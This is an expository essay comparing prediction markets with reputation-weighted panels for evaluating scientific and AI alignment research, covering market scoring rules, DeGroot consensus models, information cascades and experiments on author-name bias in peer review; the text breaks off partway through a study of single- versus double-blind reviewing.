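# Prediction markets versus reputation-weighted consensus for evaluating scientific research, including AI alignment research

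## Two ways to judge research

Research evaluation means deciding which scientific results to believe, which projects to fund and which researchers to hire. Most of it rests on the opinions of other researchers, some of which count for more than others. A reputation-weighted consensus is a group verdict in which each person's judgement counts in proportion to their standing. The weights may come from a formula or from deference, the habit of adopting another person's judgement because of who they are, without checking their reasons. Prediction markets are a proposed alternative in which people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future outcome, and observers read the price as a probability.

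Economists and psychologists have tested prediction markets on published findings, mostly in psychology and the social sciences. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend, is harder to evaluate with either method. Suppose a funder needs to rank ten alignment papers and has enough money to extend the work behind three of them.

### What a panel does with the ten papers

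The Alignment Project, a grant programme run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), applies the usual method on a large scale. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in the first round. Staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals, and 60 won funding. AISI chooses reviewers for their standing and also judges applicants partly on theirs, since its *How to apply* says a capable team has the necessary "expertise, experience, and track record".

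Other funders can then rely on the verdict. OpenAI put £5.6 million into the same programme, and its *Advancing independent research AI alignment* states that the money pays for more of the projects already vetted and does not create a new selection process. This is very nearly deference in the strict sense. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a more numerical procedure. A philanthropic funder and a set of recommenders each estimate the value of a further grant to each organisation, and the recommended sums are based on those estimates.

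Some communities make the weights explicit. On LessWrong, a web forum where alignment researchers post and argue, users earn a score called karma from other people's votes, and users with more karma can cast heavier votes. On the scale that jimrandomh and others give, a strong vote is worth 1 point from a user with no karma, 6 from a user with 1,000 karma and 16 from a user with 500,000.

For the ten papers, the funder might ask five respected researchers to rank them, give the most eminent reviewer slightly more weight, and consider each paper's citations and laboratory. This is quick, and specialists who have spent years on a method often know where it breaks even when they can't write down reasons an outsider could check. A panel can also judge importance, taste, or whether a problem is worth working on, without needing a future event to settle the question. The main weakness is that the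 weights come from past standing, which may reflect accuracy or something else. The funder can't find out which unless someone later compares the rankings with what happened.

### One contract from opening to payout

A market needs a question whose answer can be determined. Suppose one of the ten invented papers reports that a tool that monitors a language model's internal activity catches 90% of the model's false statements. The funder writes a contract that pays $1 if, by 31 October 2028, an independent team has applied the published method to new data and reported a detection rate of at least 80%, and pays nothing otherwise. Testing a published claim again with new data is called replication. A judge named by the funder decides how the contract pays out, using a rule stated in advance, and this decision is called the contract's resolution.

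Ten narrow questions will attract few traders, so the funder also pays for a market scoring rule, an automated trader that always quotes a price and can lose only a limited amount. The price starts at 50 cents. A few people who have built similar tools buy, and it rises to 55.

A researcher reads the paper, reruns some of the code and concludes that the chance of a successful replication is 70%. A contract is therefore worth 0.70 × $1, or 70 cents, to her on average. It costs 55 cents, so her expected profit is 15 cents per contract, with a 70% chance of gaining 45 cents and a 30% chance of losing 55. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) gives the rule that a trader who puts the probability at 0.7 should buy as long as the price is strictly below 70 cents. Her buying pushes the price up towards her own estimate. A sceptic who puts the chance at 40% would instead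 buy a contract that pays $1 on failure, which costs 45 cents and is worth 60 cents to him.

In practice she will probably stop buying before the price reaches 70 cents. Her money is tied up for two years, and in that time 55 cents invested elsewhere at 5% interest would grow to about 61 cents. Most people also dislike risking large sums on one event.

Suppose she buys 100 contracts at an average of 60 cents, for a total of $60. The next spring, another group reports trouble getting the tool to work, and the price drops to 35 cents. She could sell at a loss, but she holds. In September 2028, an independent team publishes a detection rate of 84%. The judge checks the report against the rule and resolves the contract as yes, and she collects $100. Throughout this period, the funder could read a probability for each of the ten papers from the market prices and rank the papers accordingly.

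As *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012) points out, traders choose questions they think they know about, and those who know more gain influence by acquiring more assets. A market therefore also weights people's judgments, but by their money and past winnings instead of their reputation.

The value of a prediction market contract can depend as much on its wording as on the science. *How to Determine the Probability of the Higgs Boson Detection* (2009) describes contracts on the betting site Intrade that paid 100 points if physicists discovered the Higgs particle by a given date. Physicists at CERN announced the discovery in July 2012, so by their terms, a contract with a December 2010 deadline was worth nothing and one with a December 2013 deadline was worth the full 100 points.

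The invented contract has a similar flaw, and another that is worse for alignment research. It pays nothing if nobody attempts the replication, even if the tool works perfectly. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, third-party audit or external red-team study (a deliberate attempt to break a system) of its central claim. This evidence is thin, because one person coded only ten papers, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to 27.8%. Still, if independent checks are anywhere near that rare, the price of a contract on a typical alignment paper would largely reflect the odds that someone attempts a replication. The academic markets avoided this problem by working with replication projects. According to *Replication Markets* (2020),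 their contracts pay on replications that researchers actually attempt, usually with more statistical power than the original study had. A single replication is still only a proxy for whether a claim is true.

### Polls and the Brier score

The funder could also run a poll instead of a market, asking people for probabilities directly and averaging their answers, with or without weights. *Predicting replicability* (2021) covers four forecasting studies in which the same researchers first answered a survey and then traded contracts that paid one token for a successful replication. The tokens were later converted into money. Because the same people did both, the comparison between poll and market is fairer than it would be with two separate groups.

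To compare them one needs a score. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over questions. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose four of the ten papers reach resolution and the invented forecasts were these:

| Paper | Market price | Poll average | Replicated? | Squared error, market | Squared error, poll |
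|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 | yes (1) | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 | no (0) | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.50 | no (0) | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.30 | no (0) | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Average | | | | 0.125 | 0.29 |

The poll scores worse than a forecast of 50% for every paper would, mostly because of one confident mistake on paper B. Yet a funder with money for two papers would have picked A and B from either column, so a better Brier score does not always lead to a better decision. A panel that gives a ranked list without probabilities cannot receive a Brier score, which is partly why markets and ordinary peer review are hard to compare directly.

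### Where the idea came from

Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, made the case for science markets in a 1990 conference paper, *Could Gambling Save Science*. The journal *Social Epistemology* published a later version in 1995. Hanson (1990) complained that academics are rewarded "mainly for telling a good story, rather than for being right". He argued that publications, grants and tenure depend on what insiders think today, whatever later happens to the idea. He made an exception for the most experimental fields, where feedback is direct and frequent enough that people who are disliked but usually right can still build a reputation.

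Hanson's remedy was "idea futures". An author words a set of rival claims, and a judging organisation agrees to choose among them at a later date. A bank then sells pairs of coupons for $10. One coupon is worth $10 if the claim holds and the other is worth $10 if it fails, so the bank carries no risk. If the claim is judged 98% valid, the first coupon pays $9.80. Where the stakes are too small to cover the judge's fee, he suggested gambling the whole pot, so that a few markets have enough money to pay the judge and the rest become worthless. He also wanted public records of trades, so that anyone could calculate how often a person had been right when they disagreed with the crowd.

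He found a precedent from around 1651, when chemical physicians shut out of the medical schools challenged their rivals to a bet of 300 florins. The two sides would divide 200 or 500 poor patients by lot, treat half each and count the funerals. His modern example was Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915. When Wegener died in 1930, his contemporaries still called it impossible. In a market, Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds implying a 20% chance that he was right. His opponents would have had to leave the estimate at 20% or bet against him to lower it.

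In this scheme, a funder subsidises a question and lets others decide who works on it. Hanson imagined a foundation spending millions on markets about the mass of the neutrino. In his example, a laboratory spends about $300,000 on a measurement, finds that the market's 4% chance of a high mass should be 0.1% at most, trades on the result before announcing it and makes $400,000. Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) objects that most traders will not have run any experiment and so contribute only opinion. Millions of dollars in a market would give some traders a reason to run one, but a few hundred dollars would not, so the objection mostly holds for small markets, which can gather little more than what people already know.

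The first replication markets grew out of Hanson's paper. According to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling can save science* (2015), Anna Dreber, an economist at the Stockholm School of Economics, was doubting a "cute" psychology result over drinks when Thomas Pfeiffer mentioned the paper. Public betting sites now also take bets on scientific questions. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reported in June 2026 that traders on Polymarket put the chance of 2026 being the hottest year on record at 34%, while the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather's projections put it at 28%. Hanson wanted the press and policymakers to treat such prices as the current consensus. Richard Borghesi, who studies prediction markets at the University of South Florida, told the magazine that the markets are a useful supplement to peer review and expert judgement but not a substitute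 for them.

### Why alignment research is hard to evaluate

Alignment research has few agreed tests of success. Someone trying to make a model better at mathematics can test it on a benchmark. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful system would take harmful actions once deployed, and nobody can safely deploy one to find out. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that researchers must therefore use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how good the proxies are as evidence about the real target. They think people are systematically unreliable at making that judgement. Navaie describes the same difficulty as proving a negative, because the researcher has to show that a system will not do something, even under pressure.

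Market contracts would be easy to write for some alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, covers ten failures, and a contract could be written on any of them because public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure them. But the paper notes that these tests are only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment and that its results may not carry over to open-ended research. A market could price the benchmark result quite well without answering the funder's larger question.

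Another problem is delay. AISI warns that methods that work on today's models may not work on more capable ones, and no one can test this until those models exist. In most sciences, slow feedback still corrects errors eventually. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment can rely on this, because the correction might come only after someone has deployed a misaligned system based on a mistaken assessment. A prediction market contract that pays out after the damage is of little help to funders or traders.

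The field is also small, with about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 by a rough count, and its judges tend to know one another. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, written from within the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in this area, notes that the fund's part-time grantmakers usually include people actively working in the field. They bring expertise, but a reviewer is also likely to have worked with the applicant or may one day be an applicant too. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. A market has the same problem, because the people best placed to trade on an alignment question are largely the same few hundred.

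### Claim, paper, programme, person

Asking whether research is good can mean asking about four different things, and evidence about one is often of little use in judging the others.

Claims are the easiest thing to bet on, and they are what people bet on in replication markets. For example, a replication can settle, at least provisionally, whether the monitoring tool catches at least 80% of false statements on new data.

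A paper contains several claims and a case for why they matter. Its main result may replicate but interest few people, or it may fail to replicate and still lead to fruitful research. Peer reviews, citation counts and forum votes all combine judgements of a paper's truth and its importance, and the two are hard to separate afterwards.

A research programme is a line of work pursued over years under one set of ideas, as continental drift was. A single result rarely settles its worth. Klett (2026), in *A New Kind of Prediction Market for Science*, gives the example of whether AI models seek reward or seek fitness, where no definitive event would settle a bet. Hanson's fallback is to let a later scientific consensus decide, but Klett objects that this means trusting opinions that may be mistaken, in a field that has not yet agreed on its basic concepts. Hanson gave a partial answer in 1990,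 arguing that any system of rewards needs some arbiter of quality and that subjects that are hard to bet on are also hard for peer reviewers to judge. That seems right, but a panel can give a useful opinion without anyone specifying what would prove it wrong, whereas a prediction market contract requires someone to specify this in advance.

The last object of judgement is the person, whom hiring committees and funders routinely assess. Hanson's *Intellectual Prestige Futures*, on Overcoming Bias, later suggested markets on individual scholars, with future historians as the judges. People who defer to a scholar apply their judgement of the person to whatever that person says next, and a good betting record can lead people to do the same. In 1990 Hanson's example of an unfairly ignored outsider was Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist who was winning 80% of his weather bets against a bookmaker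 while the official forecasters declined to take him seriously. Corbyn's success at betting on next month's weather was a poor guide to his reliability on climate change, where he later became known for rejecting the evidence that humans are causing warming.

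## Theory: how each method combines judgements

### Averaging by respect

In the best-known mathematical model of reputation-weighted consensus, published by the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1974, a group might reach agreement by repeated averaging. Each member starts with a probability and divides a total weight of 1 among everyone in the group, themselves included, according to how much they trust each person's judgement. They then replace their own probability with the weighted average of everybody's. If opinions still differ, the members repeat this with the same weights. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) recounts that the psychologist John French had earlier proposed a simpler version, in which each person moves to the plain average of the opinions they can see, whereas DeGroot allowed any weights. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing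 Outcomes* (2013) applies DeGroot's model to peer review. Reviewers read one another's reviews and revise their own, giving each colleague's view as much weight as they think it deserves.

Suppose three reviewers, A, B and C, each estimate the chance that the monitoring tool's results from the hypothetical contract will replicate. A is eminent, and all three reviewers give A's view the most weight.

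| Reviewer | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Opening estimate | After one round | After two rounds | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.692 | 0.6875 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.680 | 0.6875 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.668 | 0.6875 |

B's first revision, for example, is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65. Each round shrinks the gaps between the reviewers to a fifth of their previous size, and all three settle at about 0.69. The plain average of their opening estimates is 0.50.

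One can also calculate the final figure without working through the rounds. *The Projection Method for Reaching Consensus and the Regularized Power Limit* (2011) explains that, when the process converges, the consensus is a fixed weighted average of the opening opinions, with weights that another round of averaging would leave unchanged. Here the weights are 0.75 for A and 0.125 each for B and C. (For A, 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.75.) Applying them to the opening estimates gives 0.6875.

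A ends up with three quarters of the influence, although B and C each gave A a weight of only 0.6, because A also gives its own judgement a lot of weight. If A had kept a weight of 0.4 and given B and C 0.3 each, A's long-run weight would have been 0.5 and the group would have settled at 0.575. If A had ignored B and C entirely, everyone would have ended at 0.8, so in this model stubbornness brings as much influence as expertise does.

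Some groups never agree. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) gives DeGroot's condition for consensus, which amounts to requiring that, after some number of rounds, at least one person's initial opinion has influenced everyone's. Two research schools that give each other no weight fail this condition and settle on two different answers.

The philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner argued in their 1981 book *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* that groups should use this procedure. A post on Overcoming Bias calls their position "Meta Majoritarianism", because the group first works out how much each person's opinion should count and then averages the opinions. The argument for it is that B would be inconsistent to respect A's judgement but keep the same opinion after learning that A disagrees, since that would give A's judgement no weight.

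This is a good reason to average once. Averaging again is harder to justify, because the reviewers have learned nothing more about the tool, only that their colleagues have changed their judgements. One answer is to have each round's weights measure a different skill. The first set measures knowledge of the subject, the next measures skill at recognising people who know the subject, and so on. The basic model in *Convergence to Consensus* (Lehrer and Wagner, 1981) assumes that each person is equally skilled at every level, though the book later drops this assumption. It is a strong assumption, since an excellent experimenter may be a poor judge of theorists.

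DeGroot did not say where the weights come from, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) points out. If the reviewers' errors are unbiased and independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to the variance of each person's errors (the average squared error). A should therefore get 0.75 if A's error variance is a sixth of B's and C's, and weighting by respect then cuts the variance of the group's estimate to about half that of a plain average. If the three are equally accurate, the same weights make the variance 78% larger than that of a plain average. The process does not test whether A deserves the weight. Since everyone ends with the same opinion, *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) notes, either all of them learn the truth or none of them does.

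*(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) adds such a test with a model in which people give more weight to those who came close to the truth on earlier topics. But someone then has to find out what the truth was, as with a prediction market contract.

The model is easier to defend when there is no fact to discover. If a panel has to decide which problems matter most, the weights can represent how far each member wants to accommodate the others, and repeated averaging until they agree is a reasonable way to decide. Grant panels judge importance and likely truth together, so this defence applies to part of their work.

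### Correlated errors

Averaging works because individual errors partly cancel. Suppose n people each make an error with variance s², and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. The variance of their plain average is then

s² × [(1 − r)/n + r].

The formula comes from adding n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², then dividing by n². As n grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and the second does not change.

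With 20 reviewers and independent errors, the variance of the average is 0.05s². With a correlation of 0.3, it is 0.335s², almost seven times as much. If a typical individual error is 20 percentage points, the typical error of the average is 4.5 points when errors are independent and 11.6 when they correlate at 0.3. At that correlation, the average of 20 reviewers is about as accurate as the average of three independent ones, and even an unlimited number of reviewers would be equivalent to no more than three and a third. Reviewers who trained in the same laboratories, read the same papers and rely on the same benchmarks will tend to make the same mistakes, so a funder would often do better to add one reviewer from outside such a group than ten from within it.

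Even so, the gain from averaging can be large. Overcoming Bias' *How and When to Listen to the Crowd* reports that only 6 of the 2,231 players in a forecasting contest outperformed the crowd's average. Most of the improvement came from adding the first few forecasts from other people. Those figures are for random groups of players, and the post cautions that friends' information may overlap with one's own.

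Repeatedly averaging estimates, weighted by respect, also makes them correlated. After the first round, the three reviewers' estimates are 0.71, 0.65 and 0.59, and a funder who saw only these could think that three experts had independently leaned towards yes. Before they talked, one leaned towards yes, one was undecided and one leaned strongly towards no. A careful panel therefore records each reviewer's estimate before any discussion.

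### Information cascades

A group can also lose information when its members speak in turn, even if all are equally respected. In 1992, the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how this happens among perfectly rational people. In an information cascade, each person ignores his own information because the earlier decisions outweigh it.

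Suppose a paper is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and each reviewer who reads it privately reaches the right view 70% of the time. The reviewers announce "sound" or "flawed" in turn, hearing the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with their own reading. The first two say "sound". Their two favourable readings put the chance that the paper is sound at 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. The third reviewer reads the paper and thinks it is flawed. His reading cancels one of the earlier ones, which leaves the chance at 70%, so he also says "sound". The fourth knows that the third would have said "sound" whatever he found, so she learns nothing from his verdict and faces the same choice. From then on every reviewer says "sound", whatever they find.

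A panel like this settles on the wrong verdict about 16% of the time. If 20 reviewers with the same abilities voted in secret and the majority decided, with ties broken by a coin toss, they would be wrong about 3% of the time. Unequal standing makes cascades start sooner. If everybody knows that the first speaker is right 85% of the time and the others 70%, a reviewer who disagrees with her will go along with her verdict even if nobody else has spoken.

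Cascades are fragile, since a long list of endorsements may rest on two people's reading, and one published failure to replicate can reverse the cascade. They also depend on reviewers giving only a verdict. If each reviewer stated a probability or explained their reasons, the next could work out what the earlier ones had seen. Open discussion is only a partial remedy. *Group Judgments* (2004) describes how some members' statements lead others to withhold what they know, and how social pressure adds to the effect.

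### How an automated trader sets a price

In a market, someone has to take the other side of each bet. A well-informed person should be wary of doing so, because the offer suggests that the other trader knows something. Economists have proved several "no-trade theorems" based on this idea, in which rational traders with no motive other than profit never bet. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, add that posting an offer in a thin market gives away information with little chance of any benefit. Their remedy is a sponsor who is prepared to lose some money, so that the traders as a group can expect to gain and therefore have a reason to bet.

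Such a sponsor usually uses the logarithmic market scoring rule. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, built it from a method for paying a single forecaster. That method pays her b times the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome, plus a constant, so she maximises her expected payment by reporting honestly. Hanson then let anyone replace the current forecast, provided they make the payment due to the previous forecaster. The new forecaster gains if her forecast turns out better than the one she replaced and loses if it turns out worse.

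Traders see this as buying and selling shares. Let q be the number of shares outstanding on each outcome. The market maker keeps track of

C = b ln(sum of exp(q/b)),

where the sum runs over the outcomes, and charges each trader the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of an outcome is its own exp(q/b) divided by the sum.

For a yes-or-no contract with b = 100, C starts at 100 × ln 2, or 69.3, and a share of either outcome costs 0.50. A trader who puts the chance of "yes" at 80% buys "yes" shares until the price reaches 0.80, which takes 138.6 shares. This raises C to 100 × ln 5, or 160.9, so she pays the difference of 91.6, an average of about 0.66 a share. She collects 138.6 if the answer is yes, for a profit of 47.0, and loses the 91.6 if it is no. By her own estimate, her expected gain is 19.3. Pushing the price on to 0.90 would reduce that gain to 14.8, so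 she does best to stop at the probability she believes.

Now a sceptic sells until the price is 0.60. If the answer is yes, he loses 28.8, she gains 47.0, and the sponsor pays the difference of 18.2. This is what the sponsor would have paid a single trader for moving the price from 0.50 to 0.60. However many people trade, the sponsor's loss depends only on the opening and closing prices. *LOPMM* (2026) gives it as b times the logarithm of the closing price of the true outcome divided by its opening price. In the worst case, the closing price is 1 and the sponsor loses 100 × ln 2, or 69.3.

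That cap applies to an opening price of 0.50. A sponsor who opens at 0.10 could lose up to 230 if the answer is yes. Hanson still advises opening at the sponsor's best estimate, because that minimizes the expected loss. If 0.10 is a fair estimate, the expected loss is at most about 33.

b sets the market's liquidity. Multiplying b by ten multiplies both the cost of moving the price and the sponsor's largest possible loss by ten. Other rules can make trading easier near 0.50 or near the extremes, but Chen and Pennock prove that no rule with the same cap on losses can be more liquid at every price.

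A sponsor can also let traders bet on combinations of questions without raising the cap on its losses. Ten separate yes-or-no contracts at b = 100 put at most 693 at risk. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives the cap for a market with n outcomes as b log n. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so a single market covering all of them has the same cap of 693. Traders in that market could bet that one paper will fail to replicate if another fails, which would be useful for papers that share a method. Hanson shows that with the logarithmic rule, a bet on one result given a second leaves the probability of the second unchanged. However, updating all the prices after each trade can require an impractical amount of computation.

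The rule fixes how trades move the price, but how beliefs combine depends on how much people bet. In practice, traders stop before the price reaches their own estimate, because moving it further means taking on more risk. If every trader were rich and indifferent to risk, each would move the price to their own estimate, and the closing price would be the last trader's estimate.

### Wealth as a weight

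*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies a market in which everyone bets by the Kelly rule, which makes a bettor's wealth grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets. If the price is m and a trader thinks the probability of yes is p, she stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of her wealth on yes when p is above m, and (m − p)/m of it on no when p is below m. The paper proves that in a simple auction without a sponsor, the bets on the two sides match when the price equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

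Suppose A, B and C enter such a market with 50, 30 and 20 tokens and bet according to their opening estimates of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The price is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.59.

| Trader | Wealth | Belief | Bet | Wealth after "yes" | Wealth after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.8 | 25.6 on yes | 67.8 | 24.4 |
| B | 30 | 0.5 | 4.6 on no | 25.4 | 36.6 |
| C | 20 | 0.2 | 13.2 on no | 6.8 | 39.0 |

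After a "yes", each trader's wealth is multiplied by the probability he gave to yes and divided by the price of yes. After a "no", the probability and price of no are used instead. This is Bayes' rule if each trader's share of the money is treated as the probability that he is the forecaster to believe. If each of the three traders then gave a second contract the same probability he gave the first, its price would be 0.68 after a "yes" on the first and 0.46 after a "no".

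The same three people reached 0.69 when they averaged their judgements, weighted by respect. Both figures are weighted averages of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and they differ only because the weights differ. In the market, the weights change each time a bet settles.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a guarantee about the market's accuracy, measured by log loss. A forecaster who gave probability p to what happened has a log loss of ln(1/p), so always saying 50% gives a loss of 0.69 per question. Over any series of questions, the market's total loss is at most its best trader's total loss plus ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share of the money. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

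In one of their simulations, 100 traders who started with equal wealth and random beliefs bet 150 times on an event whose true probability was 50%. The price closely tracked the proportion of times the event had happened so far. The traders never changed their beliefs, so the price moved only because money passed from inaccurate traders to accurate ones.

### How far traders earn their weights

When a market opens, nobody has yet earned influence through accurate bets. The market can give everyone the same number of tokens, which makes the first price a plain average of their judgements. It can also let people bet their own money, but they may have inherited that money or made it in property, and an expert with no money has no influence, however good her judgement. The Kelly result shows only that the starting weights matter less as more bets settle.

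Few bets on research settle, so a prediction market can be slow to shift money to accurate forecasters. Suppose an outsider starts with 1% of the money. She assigns 80% probability to events that happen 80% of the time, while everyone else assigns them 50%. Each success multiplies the ratio of her money to theirs by 1.6, and each failure multiplies it by 0.4. After ten questions with eight successes, she holds only about 6.5% of the money. She needs about 24 settled questions to hold half. If each contract takes two years and traders bet on one at a time, this would take about 48 years. Running many contracts at once would shorten the wait, but only if the field has enough questions that can be settled.

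The accuracy guarantee has the same limitation. For a trader who starts with 1% of the money, ln(1/w) is 4.6. This is trivial over 1,000 questions, where always answering 50% would give a total log loss of 693. Over ten questions, always answering 50% would give a loss of only 6.9, so a guarantee of coming within 4.6 of the best trader's loss is weak.

A funder could also weight people this way without a market. It could poll the same people, give them equal weights at first, multiply each person's weight by the probability they gave to whatever happened, and rescale the weights to add up to 1. If people reported the beliefs they would have bet on, their weights would match their shares of wealth as Kelly bettors who started with equal money. A market adds a reason to report honestly and look for new evidence, and a way for strangers to take part without an invitation.

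Many traders will also adjust their beliefs towards the price. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a trader who stakes half of what the Kelly rule prescribes behaves exactly like one who has moved her belief halfway to the market price. If A staked half in the example, A's share of the influence would fall from a half to a third, and the price would fall from 0.59 to 0.52. A trader who accepted the price completely would not bet, and so would not affect it. The market improves in this way on averaging by respect, where B's deference to A adds to A's influence.

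Markets offer some protection against cascades for a similar reason. In the earlier example, two favourable readings would take the price to 0.84. The third reviewer, whose unfavourable reading leaves him at 70%, would have voted "sound" on a panel. In a market he can sell at any price above 0.70, which pushes the price down to reflect his doubts. But he has to know how reliable his own reading is, and the profit has to justify the effort. Traders who buy because they assume a rising price reflects someone else's knowledge can turn one uninformed bet into a trend.

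The market has no such protection against deference before trading begins. If A, B and C averaged their beliefs by respect once before betting, the price would be 0.67. If they kept averaging until they agreed, the price would be 0.69, nobody would have a reason to trade, and no money would change hands whatever the outcome. The market would then reproduce the panel's verdict and give no evidence about whether A deserved to lead the panel. Correlated errors are a problem for markets too, since a price is an average of beliefs and the traders may all have read the same misleading paper.

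The most direct challenge to reading prices as averages comes from the economist Charles Manski. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) assumes that traders have fixed budgets and care only about expected profit. Such a trader bets everything on yes if she thinks the chance is even slightly above the price, and everything on no if she thinks it is below. A price of 60 cents then means that 60% of the money belongs to people who put the chance above 60%, but it doesn't show how far above. If they all put it at 61% and everyone else puts it at 0%, the average belief is about 37%. If they put it at 100% and everyone else puts it at 59%, the average is about 84%. In general, at a price of m dollars the average belief can be anywhere between m² and 2m − m². The range is widest at 50 cents, from 25% to 75%, and narrow near $0 and $1.

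Under these assumptions, A would put 50 on yes, B and C would put their combined 50 on no, and the price would be 0.50. (B would be indifferent at that price, so would have no reason to refuse the bet.) The price would not move even if A became 99% sure. A would own everything after a "yes" and be bankrupt after a "no". Wealth would be a poor measure of accuracy, because one result would decide whose opinion counted from then on.

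Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, reply that this is a worst case. They show that the price equals the average belief if traders value money logarithmically, as Kelly bettors do, and if beliefs are unrelated to wealth. Under other common assumptions about risk, the price was typically within a percentage point of the average belief when they spread traders' beliefs over a range of ten points. They also tested the idea on the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, when a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents and polls found that about 62% of people thought he was the likelier winner. Wolfers and Zitzewitz worked out which patterns of belief could produce both numbers, and the average belief was between 54% and 59% in every version they tried.

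Their reply is convincing for questions on which people roughly agree. They also found that the gap widens as beliefs spread out and is usually largest for prices close to 0 or 1. Contested research may well be a harder case, because people who disagree about a whole approach can be 60 points apart, as A and C are.

A funder may not mind that a market price need not be the average belief. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) objects that nobody had claimed a price was the average belief, only that it was a good forecast, and that Manski offered no better way to combine what people know. That is a fair response for someone choosing which papers to build on, but accepting it means giving up the argument that prices must be good because they average beliefs with well-earned weights. The case for markets then depends on how their prices compare with outcomes and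 with the forecasts of polls and panels on the same questions.

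## Experiments and observations on reputation in research evaluation

The averaging models take each person's weight as given, so they can't show whether people with better reputations should get more weight. A funder may use authors' reputations to judge a paper and reviewers' reputations to decide whose review of it to trust. Most experiments study the effect of authors' names, because an editor can hide or change them without changing the rest of the paper.

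### One paper under two names

Vernon Smith, a winner of the 2002 Nobel memorial prize in economics, wrote a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. Smith had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar and Inoua had 42. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened when a finance journal sent the paper out for review under one name or the other.

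The editor invited 3,299 researchers, and 534 sent reports. The main comparison uses the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations named no author. These reviewers all received the same manuscript, with either Smith's name, Inoua's name, or no name on it.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
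| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Suppose an editor goes ahead with a paper only if neither of two independent reviewers recommends rejection. At these rates, the paper would pass 12% of the time under Inoua's name, 27% with no name and 60% under Smith's. Reviewers who saw Smith's name even gave higher marks to the figures and tables. Huber and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, in which a good first impression raises ratings of everything else. They doubt that personal loyalty explains the effect, since few of the reviewers are likely to have known Smith and the authors never learned who had reviewed the paper.

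Other reviewers saw a name in the invitation. Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed to review for Smith, 28.5% for Inoua and 30.7% when the invitation named nobody. Reviewers who knew the paper was Inoua's when they agreed to review it judged it less harshly than those who learned his name later. When the comparison with full anonymity included this self-selection, Inoua's disadvantage was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage was significant.

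This is strong evidence that an author's name can change a reviewer's verdict, since nothing else about the paper differed. But it comes from one paper in one field, and the gap in fame was about as wide as any in economics. Nobody knows what verdict the paper deserved, and if it was excellent, the reviewers who saw Smith's name judged it more accurately.

Real submissions allow a broader but less clean test. WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, randomly split its 2017 reviewers into two equal groups. One group could see authors' names and affiliations (single-blind review) and the other could not (double-blind review). The organisers assigned each of the 500 papers to two reviewers from each group. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) used the double-blind scores to estimate each paper's quality, then checked whether the authors'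 identities helped predict the single-blind verdicts after allowing for that quality.

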